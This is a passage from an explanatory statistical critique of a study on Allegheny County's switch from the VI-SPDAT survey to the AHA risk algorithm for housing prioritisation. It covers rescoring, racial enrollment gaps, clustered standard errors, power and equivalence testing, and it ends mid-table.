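A before-and-after comparison needs a single score, because otherwise "high risk" refers to different kinds of people in each period. Cheng and colleagues grouped clients from both periods by retrospective AHA score, which revealed the earlier racial gap among high-risk clients. Grouping clients by whichever score staff used at the time would have shown little racial gap at equal scores in either period, and an analyst would have concluded that nothing had changed.

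The choice of common score still affects what the comparison seems to show. Suppose a Black client and a white client both have an AHA score of 9, but the survey gave the Black client a 7 and the white client a 9. The white client ranked higher under the old system, and the two tie under the new one. If there were many such pairs, grouping clients by AHA score would show the closing of a gap that had disadvantaged Black clients.

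Suppose a Black client and a white client both scored 8 on the survey, but the Black client scores 9 on AHA and the white client scores 7. They ranked equally before the switch, and the Black client ranks higher after it. Grouping clients by survey score would show a gap opening against white clients. Grouping by either score would show that the switch moved Black clients up relative to white clients. Whether that corrected an unfairness or created one depends on which score better measures need. The county stopped using the survey when it adopted AHA, so the only possible comparison is the one that groups clients by AHA score.

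### What can go wrong in rescoring

A retrospective score should use only what the county's records contained on the day of the assessment. That is difficult when information arrives late, and Allegheny County DHS reports a lag of several months in obtaining health insurance claims. If a man went to the emergency room four weeks before his assessment, the live tool would probably have missed the visit, but a rerun two years later would count it unless the analyst restored the data as they stood on the assessment date. His retrospective score could then be 9 when staff saw a 7, and staff would seem to have passed over a high-risk client.

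Cheng and colleagues rescored both periods, which keeps late records from affecting only one of them. But the retrospective score may differ from the one staff used after the switch. Random differences would tend to make enrollment look less closely tied to the score than it was.

AHA probably underrates many clients who were new to the county's system, because rescoring doesn't add records that never existed. Before the switch, the data quality indicator averaged 0.96 for Black clients and 0.87 for white clients, so about 4% of Black clients and 13% of white clients had been in the system for less than 90 days. If missing records lowered each of these clients' scores by 3 points, correcting this would raise the white average by about 0.4 and the Black average by about 0.1. That would be enough to erase Black clients' 0.2-point lead in average AHA score before the switch, and that lead is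 part of the evidence that the VI-SPDAT underrated them.

Allegheny County DHS also updated the AHA model in November 2020, less than three months after launch, to add data and restore accuracy lost during the pandemic. The Centre for Social Data Analytics had warned that jail bookings and emergency room visits were falling, which would lower the scores of people whose underlying risk had not changed. Staff therefore saw scores from two versions during the study's "after" period, and Cheng and colleagues do not say which version they used for rescoring.

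The version matters because a model can be unusually accurate for people whose data was used to train it. The launch version was trained on assessments from before the study began. According to Allegheny County DHS, the November version was trained on assessments from January 2017 to September 2019, a span that includes 21 of the roughly 32 months in the study's "before" period. If the researchers used the November version, many clients were scored retrospectively by a model trained on their own later hospital stays and jail bookings. The scores would then be more accurate before the switch than after it.

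Training on people who received housing creates another problem. If housing prevents hospital stays, the model may learn that the kind of person who gets housing is at low risk. The Centre for Social Data Analytics checked the launch version for this by training a second model without anyone who had received housing, then using it to score the people left out. Their scores did not differ significantly from those the original model gave them.

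An analyst can avoid scoring clients with a model trained on their own outcomes by dividing the clients into five groups and scoring each group with a model trained on the other four. All of a client's assessments have to stay in the same group, or the model that scores some of them could have been trained on the others.

### How far the scores disagree

Cheng and colleagues compare scores using *Spearman's correlation*, which measures how similarly two scores rank the same people. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For clients assessed before the switch, the correlation between the VI-SPDAT score and the retrospective AHA score was 0.218. This is clearly above zero (p < 0.0001) but weak. One ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other, so risk groups based on the two scores would contain largely different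 people.

To put VI-SPDAT scores on AHA's ten-point scale, the researchers turned scores of 1 to 4 into a 1 and scores of 13 to 16 into a 10, and subtracted 3 from the scores in between. They chose these cut points so that the two tools would have similar numbers of clients in the lowest and highest categories. Because the conversion never reverses the order of two clients, it hardly changed the correlation (0.217).

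Cheng and colleagues' conversion does not make a 9 on one scale mean the same level of risk as a 9 on the other. The Centre for Social Data Analytics used a different conversion, which put about a tenth of assessments at each score. A VI-SPDAT score of 10 becomes a 9 under the Centre's method but a 7 under Cheng and colleagues', so the same client would be high-risk in one analysis and medium-risk in the other.

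The choice of scale also accounts for part of the apparent rise in risk in the housing study. Cheng and colleagues write that the move to AHA put more clients of both races in the higher risk categories. But their conversion turns a typical survey score of 8 into a 5, while the average retrospective AHA score for the same period was already above 6.

AHA and Alt-AHA scores are even less closely related. Among the 399 assessments with both scores, the correlation was −0.02, not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.64). Clients with AHA scores of 1 to 3 typically scored higher on Alt-AHA. But staff had reason to distrust the AHA score for most clients with both scores, so the two tools might agree better for clients with fuller records. Staff sometimes used Alt-AHA because a client had used few services, and this alone could weaken the correlation. If they mainly picked clients who had a low AHA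 score but seemed to be in serious trouble, the sample would contain few people who scored low on both.

### Does the result depend on how the score enters the regression?

Cheng and colleagues reran their analysis of the racial gap with two other versions of the retrospective AHA score. One replaces the three risk groups with the score itself, from 1 to 10. Its triple term, Black × Post × Score, is 0.172 with a standard error of 0.090, just short of significance at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.057). With each extra point of risk, the change in the gap was 0.172 more favorable to Black clients in log-odds. Adding up the coefficients gives the gap at any score:

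| AHA score | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.04 | −0.49 | −0.53 |
| 7 | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| 10 | −0.46 | +0.04 | +0.50 |

This resembles the pattern in the three risk groups, but the model assumes that the change in the gap follows a straight line across scores. If the gap changed only among clients who scored 9 or 10, the line would still tilt, and it could show a worsening at low scores that never happened.

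The other version compares clients who scored 9 or 10 with everyone else. Its triple term is 0.424 (standard error 0.350, p ≈ 0.23), less than half the 0.93 in the three-group model, even though the estimated change among high-risk clients is almost the same. The term is smaller because the comparison group now includes medium-risk clients, whose gap barely changed.

The researchers regard these results as support for their main finding because none of the triple terms is statistically significant. The agreement shows that the finding does not depend on dividing clients into three groups. But the three models are not independent evidence, because they all use the same 6,143 assessments, the same retrospective score and the same assumptions about trends. An error in any of those would affect all three. Although none of the results is significant, the first came much closer to the threshold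 than the others. A more demanding check would change the score or the sample, for example by using another version of AHA or including the clients whom the regressions leave out.

### The missing Alt-AHA assessments

The regressions exclude all 399 assessments in which staff used Alt-AHA. These all took place after the switch, when they made up 18% of assessments. They accounted for about 24.5% of white clients' assessments but only 11.8% of Black clients'. Similar people assessed before the switch stay in the sample because Alt-AHA did not exist yet.

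Dropping clients with thin records after the switch to the new algorithm can make a gap appear to change even when enrollment rates stay the same. Suppose 80 of 100 white clients have full records and enroll at 20%, while the other 20 have thin records and enroll at 30%. Among 100 Black clients, 90 have full records and enroll at 20%, and 10 have thin records and enroll at 15%. The overall rates are 22% for white clients and 19.5% for Black clients, a gap of −2.5 percentage points. If the same rates continue after the switch but the analyst drops everyone with thin records, the gap becomes zero.

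This is a real risk in the housing data. Among clients assessed with Alt-AHA after the switch, white clients enrolled about twice as often as Black clients, so excluding these clients shrinks the raw gap from −3.8 points to about −1. The gap was −3.1 points before the switch, so it would seem to have narrowed by about 2 points instead of widening by 0.7.

The regressions hold client characteristics and the AHA score fixed, which may remove some of this bias. But they do not control for data quality, and clients with sparse records tend to get low AHA scores. The problem is therefore probably worst in the low-risk group, which is the base for both triple terms.

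An analyst with the county's data could test for the bias in several ways:

- **Include everyone.** Clients who took Alt-AHA have AHA scores too, so the regressions could use all 6,542 assessments. The AHA score would be a poor guide to some clients' place in the ranking, but the sample would follow the same rule in both periods.
- **Exclude thin records from both periods.** The regressions could drop every client with a data quality indicator below 1, whether or not staff used Alt-AHA. The result would apply only to people with longer histories in the county.
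- **Reweight the earlier period.** A model based on assessments after the switch could estimate each earlier client's chance of getting Alt-AHA. A client with a 60% chance would then count as 0.4 of a client, to match how many people like them remain in the later sample.

The second and third approaches can't fully reproduce staff decisions because workers recorded reasons, such as not living consistently in the county, that may not appear in the data for earlier clients. If all three approaches gave similar answers, the exclusion would be less likely to explain the study's findings.

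### Does AHA measure need?

Developers often summarize a score's accuracy with the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later had the event, such as a jail booking, had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counted as half. The AUC is 50% for a score that does no better than a coin flip and 100% for one that ranks everyone who had the event above everyone who did not.

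Suppose three people who later went to jail had scores of 9, 7 and 4, and two who did not had scores of 6 and 3. Pairing each person who went to jail with each person who did not gives six pairs. The person who went to jail has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 83%.

The Centre for Social Data Analytics reports these figures for the launch version and its alternatives:

| Event within 12 months | VI-SPDAT | Alt-AHA | AHA |
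|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health inpatient stay | 59% | 78% | 83% |
| Frequent emergency room visits | 57% | 74% | 79% |
| Jail booking | 57% | 70% | 71% |

The Alt-AHA figures may be slightly too high because they include people whose answers helped train the algorithm. The comparison could also be unfair to the VI-SPDAT, since people who scored high on that survey were more likely to get housing, which may have prevented some of these events. But the developers found that VI-SPDAT scores were also poor predictors among people who received no housing.

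AHA's higher AUCs show that it better predicts the events its developers chose, but those events may not capture need. The Centre notes that someone without transport may visit the emergency room less often than a healthier person who can get there. The health records cover only care paid for by Medicaid or the county, although more than 90% of clients had Medicaid or no insurance. Jail bookings depend on police decisions as well as on a client's circumstances. AHA will overstate Black clients' need relative to white clients' if police book Black people more readily for the same conduct, and understate it if Black clients have less access to hospitals. Either error would distort the racial gap at equal AHA scores.

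Checking the score against deaths depends less on who uses services. In the Centre's data, people with an AHA score of 10 were 3.6 times as likely to die within a year as people with lower scores. Allegheny County DHS gives a smaller figure of 2.09 (95% confidence interval 1.57 to 2.60). Both figures suggest that AHA identifies people in real danger, but they don't show that a given score means the same danger for Black and white clients.

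The developers' models of future homelessness did poorly on the same check. The people those models ranked highest were no more likely to die than everyone else, and the estimates suggested a lower risk of death. One reason is that a person has to survive to keep appearing in the records. The Centre concluded that people who look homeless for a long time in the data are unlikely to be those at greatest risk of actual homelessness, and it excluded future homelessness as an outcome.

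The county later reversed that choice. In August 2025 it began using an update, documented in January 2026, that adds the risk of any shelter stay or street outreach contact within a year. Allegheny County DHS argues that long-term housing effectively eliminates the risk of future homelessness, so the people most likely to become homeless again have the most to gain from it. The update brings the score closer to measuring who would benefit from housing, as well as who is in danger.

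Homelessness, the new outcome, contributes up to 15 of the 30 possible points, and the three original outcomes contribute up to 5 each. The man in the earlier example, who had 9 points out of 15, would have 9 out of 30 if his predicted risk of homelessness were very low. Someone in the highest risk group for homelessness and the lowest for everything else would go from 0 points to 15 and overtake him.

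The update raised the AUC for homelessness from 0.54 to 0.68. The earlier version was little better than chance at predicting who would return to a shelter or the street. For the other outcomes, the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.71 for inpatient stays and fell by 0.02 for emergency visits and 0.01 for jail bookings.

The high-risk group changed too. Among single adults with a score of 10, the share of women fell from 30% to 23%, while the Black share was almost the same (52% before and 53% after). *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023), a web page the county has since revised, shows a larger rise in the Black share of all clients scoring 10, from 46% to 50%. Even if the racial mix stays the same, the group can contain different people, so its racial gap in enrollment may differ.

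Rerunning the housing study with the updated score would show how much the findings depend on the definition of risk, but the analyst would need to retrain the model first. The county trained it on assessments from 2016 to 2024, which cover the whole study period, and left out people assigned permanent supportive housing or rapid rehousing. The training data therefore include the outcomes of many clients who did not enroll, but not of most who did. The model's scores could differ between the two groups for that reason alone, which would bias a study of who enrolls.

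## Repeated assessments, standard errors and null results

The housing study counts assessments, and some clients have more than one. Suppose staff assess a man in March, lose touch with him and take him off the waiting list, then assess him again when he phones in October. He has the same disability, veteran status and unreliable phone, so his second result is partly predictable from his first and adds less information than a new client's first assessment.

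Treating the same person's two assessments as independent usually makes the standard error too small. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that such standard errors can greatly overstate an estimate's precision.

### The cluster-robust formula

The usual solution is to treat each client's assessments as a *cluster*. A clustered standard error allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster, but assumes that different clusters are independent. For a single enrollment rate, the calculation has four steps:

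1. Subtract the rate from each outcome (1 for enrolled, 0 for not enrolled) to get an error for each assessment.
2. Add up each client's errors.
3. Square each client's total, then add the squares together.
4. Divide by the square of the number of assessments. The result is the variance, and its square root is the standard error.

The ordinary standard error formula squares each error before adding them. Suppose the enrollment rate is 20% and a client fails to enroll after either of two assessments, so each of his errors is −0.2. Squaring them first gives 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, while adding them first gives −0.4, which is 0.16 when squared.

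MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the version for a linear regression:

Variance = (X′X)⁻¹ × (sum over clients of s s′) × (X′X)⁻¹

X is the table of characteristics, with one row for each assessment. For each client, s is the sum of each assessment's error multiplied by that assessment's characteristics, and it plays the same role as the total in step 2. Most software also multiplies the result by a small correction for the number of clusters and coefficients. The formula for logistic regression has the same structure but a different outer term. Cheng and colleagues cluster by client ID in their regressions.

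Clustering by client can make the standard error smaller as well as larger. At an enrollment rate of 20%, a client who enrolls after the second assessment but not the first has errors of −0.2 and +0.8. Squaring each error and then adding gives 0.68, while adding the errors first and then squaring, as clustering does, gives 0.36. This pattern could be common on a housing waiting list, because clients who return for another assessment are mostly those who did not get a place. If at most one of a client's two assessments could end in enrollment, the correlation between their errors would be −0.25 at the same 20% rate. But if the data credited a single enrollment to both assessments, the correlation would be strongly positive. An analyst therefore has to know how the records link enrollments to assessments before predicting whether clustering will raise or lower the standard error.

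### How much repeated assessments matter

If every client has the same number of assessments, *m*, and any two assessments of the same client have the same correlation, *ρ*, the formula reduces to a multiplier called the *design effect*:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Repeated assessments multiply the variance by the design effect and the standard error by its square root. The file that Allegheny County DHS assembled to retrain AHA has 18,008 assessments of 13,942 clients from 2016 to 2024, or about 1.29 per client. If the correlation between assessments of the same client is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 1.15, and standard errors grow by about 7%.

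This is an underestimate because some clients have more assessments than others. About 21% have more than one. When cluster sizes differ, *m* should be the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of assessments, which gives more weight to clients who appear often. Even if nobody in the county's file had more than three assessments, *m* would be 1.58 instead of 1.29, and standard errors would grow by at least 13%. The county also made sure that no client appeared in the file twice within 180 days, so the full records probably contain more repeats.

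An adjustment of that size can change a borderline result. Cheng and colleagues also ran t-tests on the raw enrollment rates, and the results are close to those from treating every assessment as independent. For the racial gap after the switch, the t-statistic was −2.15 (p = 0.03). If the true standard error were 13% larger, the t-statistic would be about −1.9, no longer significant at the 5% level. The gap before the switch, with a t-statistic of −2.72, would still be significant.

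### Clients who appear in both periods

The design effect assumes that all of a client's assessments fall on the same side of the comparison. If a client is in both periods, whatever is constant about him affects both rates and partly cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. Suppose an agency has 200 assessments before a switch and 200 after it, with an enrollment rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 between assessments of the same client:

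| Who the 400 assessments cover | Standard error of the change in the rate |
|---|---|
| 400 clients, once each | 4.0 points |
| 200 clients, each assessed twice in the same period | 4.9 points |
| 200 clients, each assessed once before and once after | 2.8 points |

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) gives a textbook formula that accounts for this. It multiplies the within-cluster correlation of the errors by the within-cluster correlation of the variable of interest, here Post. If all of a client's assessments fall in one period, Post is the same for each of them and the variance goes up. If each client is assessed once in each period, the within-cluster correlation of Post is negative and the variance goes down.

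The same reasoning applies to the change in the racial gap, since a client's recorded race normally stays the same. The clustered formula handles any mixture of these cases, so an analyst does not need to know the correlation in advance. Keeping only the clients who appear in both periods to gain precision would be a mistake, because these clients were still homeless, or homeless again, long after their first assessment, and the tool may affect them differently from everyone else.

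### What clustering by client misses

Two clients can also have related outcomes if they share a caseworker or provider. One caseworker may be better than another at documenting a disability, and one provider may enroll people faster. Allegheny County DHS used the caseworker's ID as a predictor in its model of who gets housing, so an analyst with the county's data could check how much caseworkers matter.

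Even a very weak correlation matters when clusters are large. Suppose 20 caseworkers handled the 2,219 assessments after the switch, or about 111 each. If enrollment outcomes for clients of the same caseworker had a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect would be 1 + 110 × 0.01 = 2.1, and the standard error of the overall enrollment rate would be about 45% larger.

The racial gap is less sensitive to this problem. A caseworker who raises every client's chances by 5 points raises both the Black and the white rate, so most of that effect cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. A problem remains if the racial gap differs from one caseworker to another. Adding a separate term for each caseworker to the regression would not solve it, because that removes only the part of a caseworker's effect that is the same for all clients.

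Abadie and colleagues simulated about 100,000 people in 100 clusters, where a treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half. Clustering raised the standard error from 0.004 to 0.100, even though the errors and the treatment each had a within-cluster correlation of only 0.001. This happened because the formula depends on the within-cluster correlation of the product of the two, which was 0.5.

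They argue that the smaller standard error was nevertheless the right one. They had drawn people at random from all 100 clusters, so no cluster was missing from the data, and they had assigned the treatment person by person. They say analysts should cluster if they sampled only some of the clusters or if whole clusters received the treatment together, whether or not clustering changes the standard error. Clustering by caseworker therefore depends on the question. All of the county's caseworkers are in the data if it wants to know what happened with the staff it had, but differences between caseworkers are part of the uncertainty if another county wants to know what to expect with different staff.

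### Shocks that more clients can't average away

Some events affect nearly everyone of one race in one period. Suppose an outreach team that serves mostly Black neighborhoods loses its funding in the months after an agency switches algorithms. Many Black clients become harder to reach, and their enrollment rate falls for a reason unrelated to the score. Data on more Black clients from the same months would make the estimate of the lower rate more precise, but would not show what caused it.

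The change in the gap is calculated from four rates, two for each race. Suppose each rate is subject to an independent shock with a typical size of 1 percentage point. In the housing study, chance differences in who was assessed (sampling error) give the change a standard error of about 2.1 points. The shocks raise it to √(2.1² + 4 × 1²), or 2.9 points. With a hundred times as many clients, the sampling error would almost vanish, but the total standard error would still be 2.0 points.

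Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, showed that standard errors can be far too small when researchers ignore such shocks. They invented laws, picking 25 states and a starting year at random for each, and estimated each law's "effect" on wages using survey data on about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999. Since the laws did not exist, about 5% of the estimates should have been significant at the 5% level, but 67.5% were when the standard errors were not adjusted for grouping.

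Allowing for correlation among women in the same state and year reduced this to 44%. Most of the remaining excess arose because a state with unusually high wages in one year tended to have them in the next, so its 21 years of data were not 21 independent observations. The average state had more than 500 women in the data each year, so small samples did not explain the excess.

Allegheny County has a more extreme version of the same problem. MacKinnon and colleagues advise against ever clustering at a finer level than the one at which the treatment was assigned. The county gave the new tool to everyone at once, so the whole county is one cluster, and a single cluster provides no information about how much clusters vary. The client-clustered standard errors in the housing study are useful, but they measure only part of the uncertainty about the tool's effect.

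### Remedies and their limits

With several counties, an analyst could treat each county's change in the racial gap as a single observation. Donald and Lang (2007), in *Inference with Difference-in-Differences and Other Panel Data*, developed tests for comparisons with few groups. As Roth and colleagues explain, their approach uses a t-distribution with *J* − 2 degrees of freedom, where *J* is the number of groups. With ten counties, some using a new tool and some not, an estimate must be 2.31 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of the usual 1.96. With four counties, the threshold is 4.30. The test assumes that each county has many clients and that shocks are normally distributed with the same spread everywhere, which is hard to check with so few counties. The test can't be run if the only two groups are Black and white clients in one county, because that leaves no degrees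 of freedom.

Other methods relax some of those assumptions but need more data. Bertrand and colleagues found that allowing for any pattern of correlation over time within each state worked well with 50 states but less well with only a few. Averaging each state's data into one figure before the change and one after worked with as few as ten states, provided the test accounted for the small number of observations. The *cluster bootstrap*, which repeatedly redraws or reweights whole clusters to see how much the estimate varies, can also be unreliable when only a few clusters receive the treatment.

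A *permutation test* measures how unusual Allegheny's result is compared with those of counties that did not switch tools. The analyst pretends that each of the other counties switched in August 2020, calculates the change in its gap and ranks Allegheny's change among the results. With 19 other counties, Allegheny's change would have to be the most extreme of the 20 to reach the 5% level. Roth and colleagues note that the test requires the treatment to be as good as randomly assigned. That assumption fails if a county replaces its tool because of concerns about racial bias.

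An analyst with data from only one county could instead treat each quarter as one observation. The study period has about 17 quarters, roughly 11 before the switch and 6 after. The spread of the quarterly gaps reflects small samples and shocks that last a few weeks. But it misses persistent shocks such as the pandemic, which affected many quarters in a row.

The last option is to stop treating the shocks as random. Roth and colleagues illustrate it with a well-known comparison of employment in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, and Pennsylvania, which did not. An analyst can accept that there are only two states, calculate standard errors from the sampled businesses alone, treat any state-wide shock as a violation of parallel trends, and then ask how large a violation would change the conclusion. This option suits Allegheny County best. The client-clustered standard error covers chance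 variation among clients, and the analyst adds an explicit allowance for anything else that might have made the two groups diverge.

Clustering by client works less well when only a few clients enroll, as in the low-risk group after the switch, because one person with three assessments could noticeably affect the result. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend re-estimating the coefficient leaving out one cluster (here, one client) at a time. The spread of those estimates gives a standard error that tends to be more reliable than the usual one, and the individual estimates show whether the result depends on one or two people.

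### What the null result rules out

Cheng and colleagues found no significant change in the racial gap. Such a *null result* could mean that the gap barely changed, or that the study had little chance of detecting a change. A confidence interval helps distinguish the two because it shows which changes in the gap are compatible with the data.

The raw gap changed by −0.7 points. If all the assessments were independent, the variance of that change would be the sum of the variances of the four enrollment rates, each equal to rate × (1 − rate) / number of assessments. This gives a standard error of 2.07 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −4.8 to +3.4 points, which includes both the gap more than doubling and the gap closing completely. If the standard error were 13% larger, the interval would run from about −5.3 to +3.9 points.

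*Power* is the chance that a study gets a significant result when there is a real change of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which requires a true change of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach the significance threshold, plus 0.84 so that the estimate passes it four times out of five). In the housing data, that is 5.8 points, nearly twice the initial gap of 3.1 points. Even if the switch had eliminated the gap, a test on the raw rates would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the change.

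Waiting for more data would help only up to a point. The period after the switch has fewer assessments, so it accounts for about 70% of the variance, and the county can keep adding to it. But the county can't collect more assessments from the years when it used the VI-SPDAT. Even with unlimited data after the switch, uncertainty in the "before" gap would leave a standard error of 1.1 points and a detectable change of about 3.1 points. The county could extend the earlier period back to 2016, but more of it would then fall under the old rules for matching scores to programs.

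Low power also makes significant results misleading. An estimate from this comparison would have to be at least 4.1 points from zero to be significant. If the true change were 1.5 points, any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 2.7 times the true change.

Comparing statistical significance before and after the switch is also a mistake. Suppose the gap had stayed at −3.1 points. Because the later sample is about half the size, the gap would have been only 1.8 standard errors from zero, and so not significant. An agency could then have reported a significant disparity under the old tool and no significant disparity under the new one, even though the gap was the same.

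### Why interactions need much larger samples

Estimating a change in the gap takes more data than estimating the gap itself. Suppose an agency has *N* assessments, split evenly by race, and each outcome has variance *σ*². The gap compares two groups of *N*/2, so its estimate has variance 4*σ*²/*N*. The change in the gap compares four groups of *N*/4, so its estimate has variance 16*σ*²/*N*. The standard error is twice as large, so estimating the change as precisely as the gap takes four times as many assessments.

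The change is also usually smaller than the gap. If a new tool halves the gap, detecting that change takes 16 times as many assessments as detecting the original gap with the same power. Testing whether the change differs between two equally large risk groups splits the data into eight groups and doubles the standard error again.

The standard errors in the housing study grow in this way. These figures come from the regression with one race coefficient and from the version that separates scores of 9 and 10 from all others:

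| What the coefficient measures | Standard error, in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Racial gap among all clients, both periods together | 0.08 |
| Racial gap among clients who score 1 to 8, before the switch | 0.12 |
| Change in that gap after the switch | 0.24 |
| Change among clients who score 9 or 10, minus the change among the others | 0.35 |

Estimating the last quantity as precisely as the first would take about 19 times as much data. The three-group model, which has a small base group, is even less precise. Its high-risk triple term is 0.93 with a standard error of 0.69, which corresponds to a ratio of odds ratios of about 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 9.8. The true ratio would have to be almost 7 for the model to have 80% power to detect it.

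The change in the high-risk group's own gap, +0.34, is more informative. The approximate standard error of 0.26 calculated earlier means that the odds ratio between Black and white high-risk clients could have changed by a factor of anything from 0.84 to 2.3. The data are compatible with both a somewhat larger disadvantage for high-risk Black clients after the switch and a large improvement. If the switch had eliminated the initial high-risk gap of 0.35, the chance of a significant result would have been a little over one in four.

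Cheng and colleagues carefully write in their abstract that they do not find evidence of a decrease in disparities. Later they make the stronger claim that enrollment at medium and high risk changed by similar amounts for both races. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that.

The triple term closest to significance comes from the model that uses the 1-to-10 score. Its confidence interval runs from −0.005 to +0.35 per point of score. Because almost all of this interval is above zero, there is more reason to test the term again with new data than if the interval were centered on zero.

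### Testing for a change too small to matter

Researchers use equivalence tests to check earlier trends, and can also use them to show that the gap did not change much. An equivalence test limits the risk of reporting no meaningful change when there was one, whereas an ordinary test limits the risk of reporting a change that did not happen. With an equivalence test, a small sample therefore doesn't make it easier to report "no difference", as it does with an ordinary test.

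The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest change in either direction that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the change was above the lower end of this margin and below the upper end. Running each test at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside the margin.

In Allegheny County, the 90% interval for the change in the raw gap runs from about −4.1 to +2.7 points. The data could establish equivalence only with a margin of more than 4.1 points in each direction, which is larger than the county's initial gap. A margin of 1 point, or 10 enrollments per 1,000 assessments, would be easier to defend. But the study would have needed roughly 240,000 assessments, instead of 6,542, to have an 80% chance of passing that test if the true change were zero.

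An agency that is mainly worried about doing harm can use a one-sided *non-inferiority test* to check whether the data rule out a widening of more than, say, 2 points. Here they do not, because the lower limit is −4.1.

### Calculating power in advance

The county could have discovered most of these limits before it launched AHA. By August 2020 it had the enrollment rates and numbers of assessments for the VI-SPDAT years, and it could predict how many people it would assess in the next year or two. The calculation has four steps:

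1. Choose the smallest change in the gap that would affect a decision, such as halving it.
2. Estimate the standard error from past enrollment rates and the expected number of assessments, with an allowance for repeated assessments.
3. Multiply the standard error by 2.8 to get the change that the study could detect with 80% power.
4. Repeat the calculation for each risk group and each interaction in the plan.

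The effect size in the first step should be based on what matters to the agency, not on the effect the study found, because power calculated from the estimated effect only restates the p-value. The power calculation covers only chance variation among clients, so a study that appears large enough can still be too small once shocks are included.

If the detectable change is much larger than the one that matters, the agency can combine its data with other counties', plan a longer follow-up or choose a service with more cases. In one larger study of child protection screening, for example, the estimated change in a racial gap has a standard error of 0.7 points, so a change of about 2 points is detectable. The agency can also drop interactions it can't realistically estimate and set an equivalence margin before anyone sees the results, which reduces the temptation to choose a margin that the data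 will meet.

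## Why similar scores did not lead to similar enrollment

Under the VI-SPDAT, differences in scores could explain the racial gap in enrollment, because white clients scored higher and clients with equal scores enrolled at similar rates. After the switch to the AHA, Black clients had a higher average score (7.1, compared with 6.6 for white clients), yet white clients still enrolled more often. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes that the model "has been shown to improve equity in the allocation of housing resources," but its evidence is an audit from before the launch, which could not measure later enrollment.

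### From a score to a place

A client must pass several steps to enroll, and the enrollment rate is the product of the pass rates at each step. Suppose that 90% of white clients qualify for a program, 80% of those are still on the list when their turn comes, 40% of those get a referral, and 80% of referrals end in enrollment. The enrollment rate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 23.04%. If Black clients have the same scores and the same pass rates, except that only 70% are still on the list, their enrollment rate is 20.16%, a gap of −2.9 points.

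In Allegheny County, a gap could open at any of these points:

- **Choice of tool.** The higher of two scores counts, so a client who also takes the Alt-AHA survey has a second chance at a high score.
- **Eligibility.** The Centre for Social Data Analytics designed the rules to measure need by AHA score and history of chronic homelessness together, so two people with a 9 can have different priority. Some beds are also reserved. Of 101 permanent supportive housing beds that it expected to open for single people in a year, eight were for veterans.
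- **Staying reachable.** When the county first centralized its waiting list, providers often called as many as 20 people to fill one opening, according to Allegheny County DHS. One man had joined the list during a quarrel with his grandmother and had made peace with her by the time an offer came.
- **Referral and acceptance.** Allegheny County DHS includes the score in the referral, so providers see it too. Providers have to take the clients the county sends, but the county's instructions to them, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Referral Management* (2025), also cover "program denial," so some referrals evidently fail.

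These steps already mattered under the old survey. In the Centre's pre-launch simulation, which assumed that staff would follow the ranking, Black clients got 127 of 415 beds (31%) under the VI-SPDAT and 203 (49%) under AHA. Of the single adults in the housing study who enrolled, 46% were Black before the switch and 47% after. The simulation also covered youth and people of other or unknown race, so the shares are not strictly comparable, but its forecast was close for AHA and far too low for the VI-SPDAT. Part of the reason the gap did not narrow may be that the old system never disadvantaged Black clients as much as its scores alone would have.

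### Who took the survey

The developers expected staff to need Alt-AHA in fewer than 10% of cases, and the county estimated about 5%. Cheng and colleagues found that staff used it in 18% of assessments after the switch (24.5% for white clients and 11.8% for Black clients).

Limited records in the county's system explain much of the difference. The average data quality indicator after the switch was 0.82 for white clients and 0.91 for Black clients, so about 18% of white clients and 9% of Black clients had been in the system for less than 90 days. At least another 6% of white clients and 3% of Black clients took the survey for some other reason.

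Staff's common reasons for giving the alternative survey to clients of both races included a poor quality indicator and not living consistently in the county. Staff also often cited low service use for white clients and the lack of an identification number at first contact for Black clients. Low service use is not one of the four situations in which the rules require the survey, so citing it suggests staff discretion. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the same practice in an unnamed US county with a tool that works like AHA. Workers there give the alternative survey when they believe the score underestimates someone's vulnerability. In rare cases, they request priority for a client whose vulnerability both scores seem to underestimate.

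The extra chance at a high score could have offset Black clients' higher average AHA scores. The survey score replaced the AHA score for 20.7% of white clients and 8.0% of Black clients. If the survey score were 4 points higher than the AHA score in each of these cases, the average posted score would be 7.4 for both races.

### Enrollment after the survey

Cheng and colleagues report that 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients "assessed via Alt-AHA" enrolled. That sounds like everyone who took the survey, but the numbers don't fit. Of the 399 surveyed clients, 135 were Black, and no whole number out of 135 comes to 15.4%. The rates do fit the smaller group whose Alt-AHA score became the posted score, with 67 of 223 white clients and 14 of 91 Black clients enrolling. Those counts also reproduce the published t-statistic of −2.72. (The paper's text puts this group at 370 people,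 but its percentages give 314.)

The unrounded regression results in the first version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues imply that 73 of the 264 white clients surveyed (27.7%) and 20 of the 135 Black clients surveyed (14.8%) enrolled. Dropping all 399 surveyed clients therefore leaves a raw gap of −1.7 points, somewhat larger than the earlier figure of about −1, which applied the published rates to the whole group.

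The researchers then ran logistic regressions on the surveyed clients, adding controls in stages:

| Held fixed | Coefficient on Black (standard error) | Assessments |
|---|---|---|
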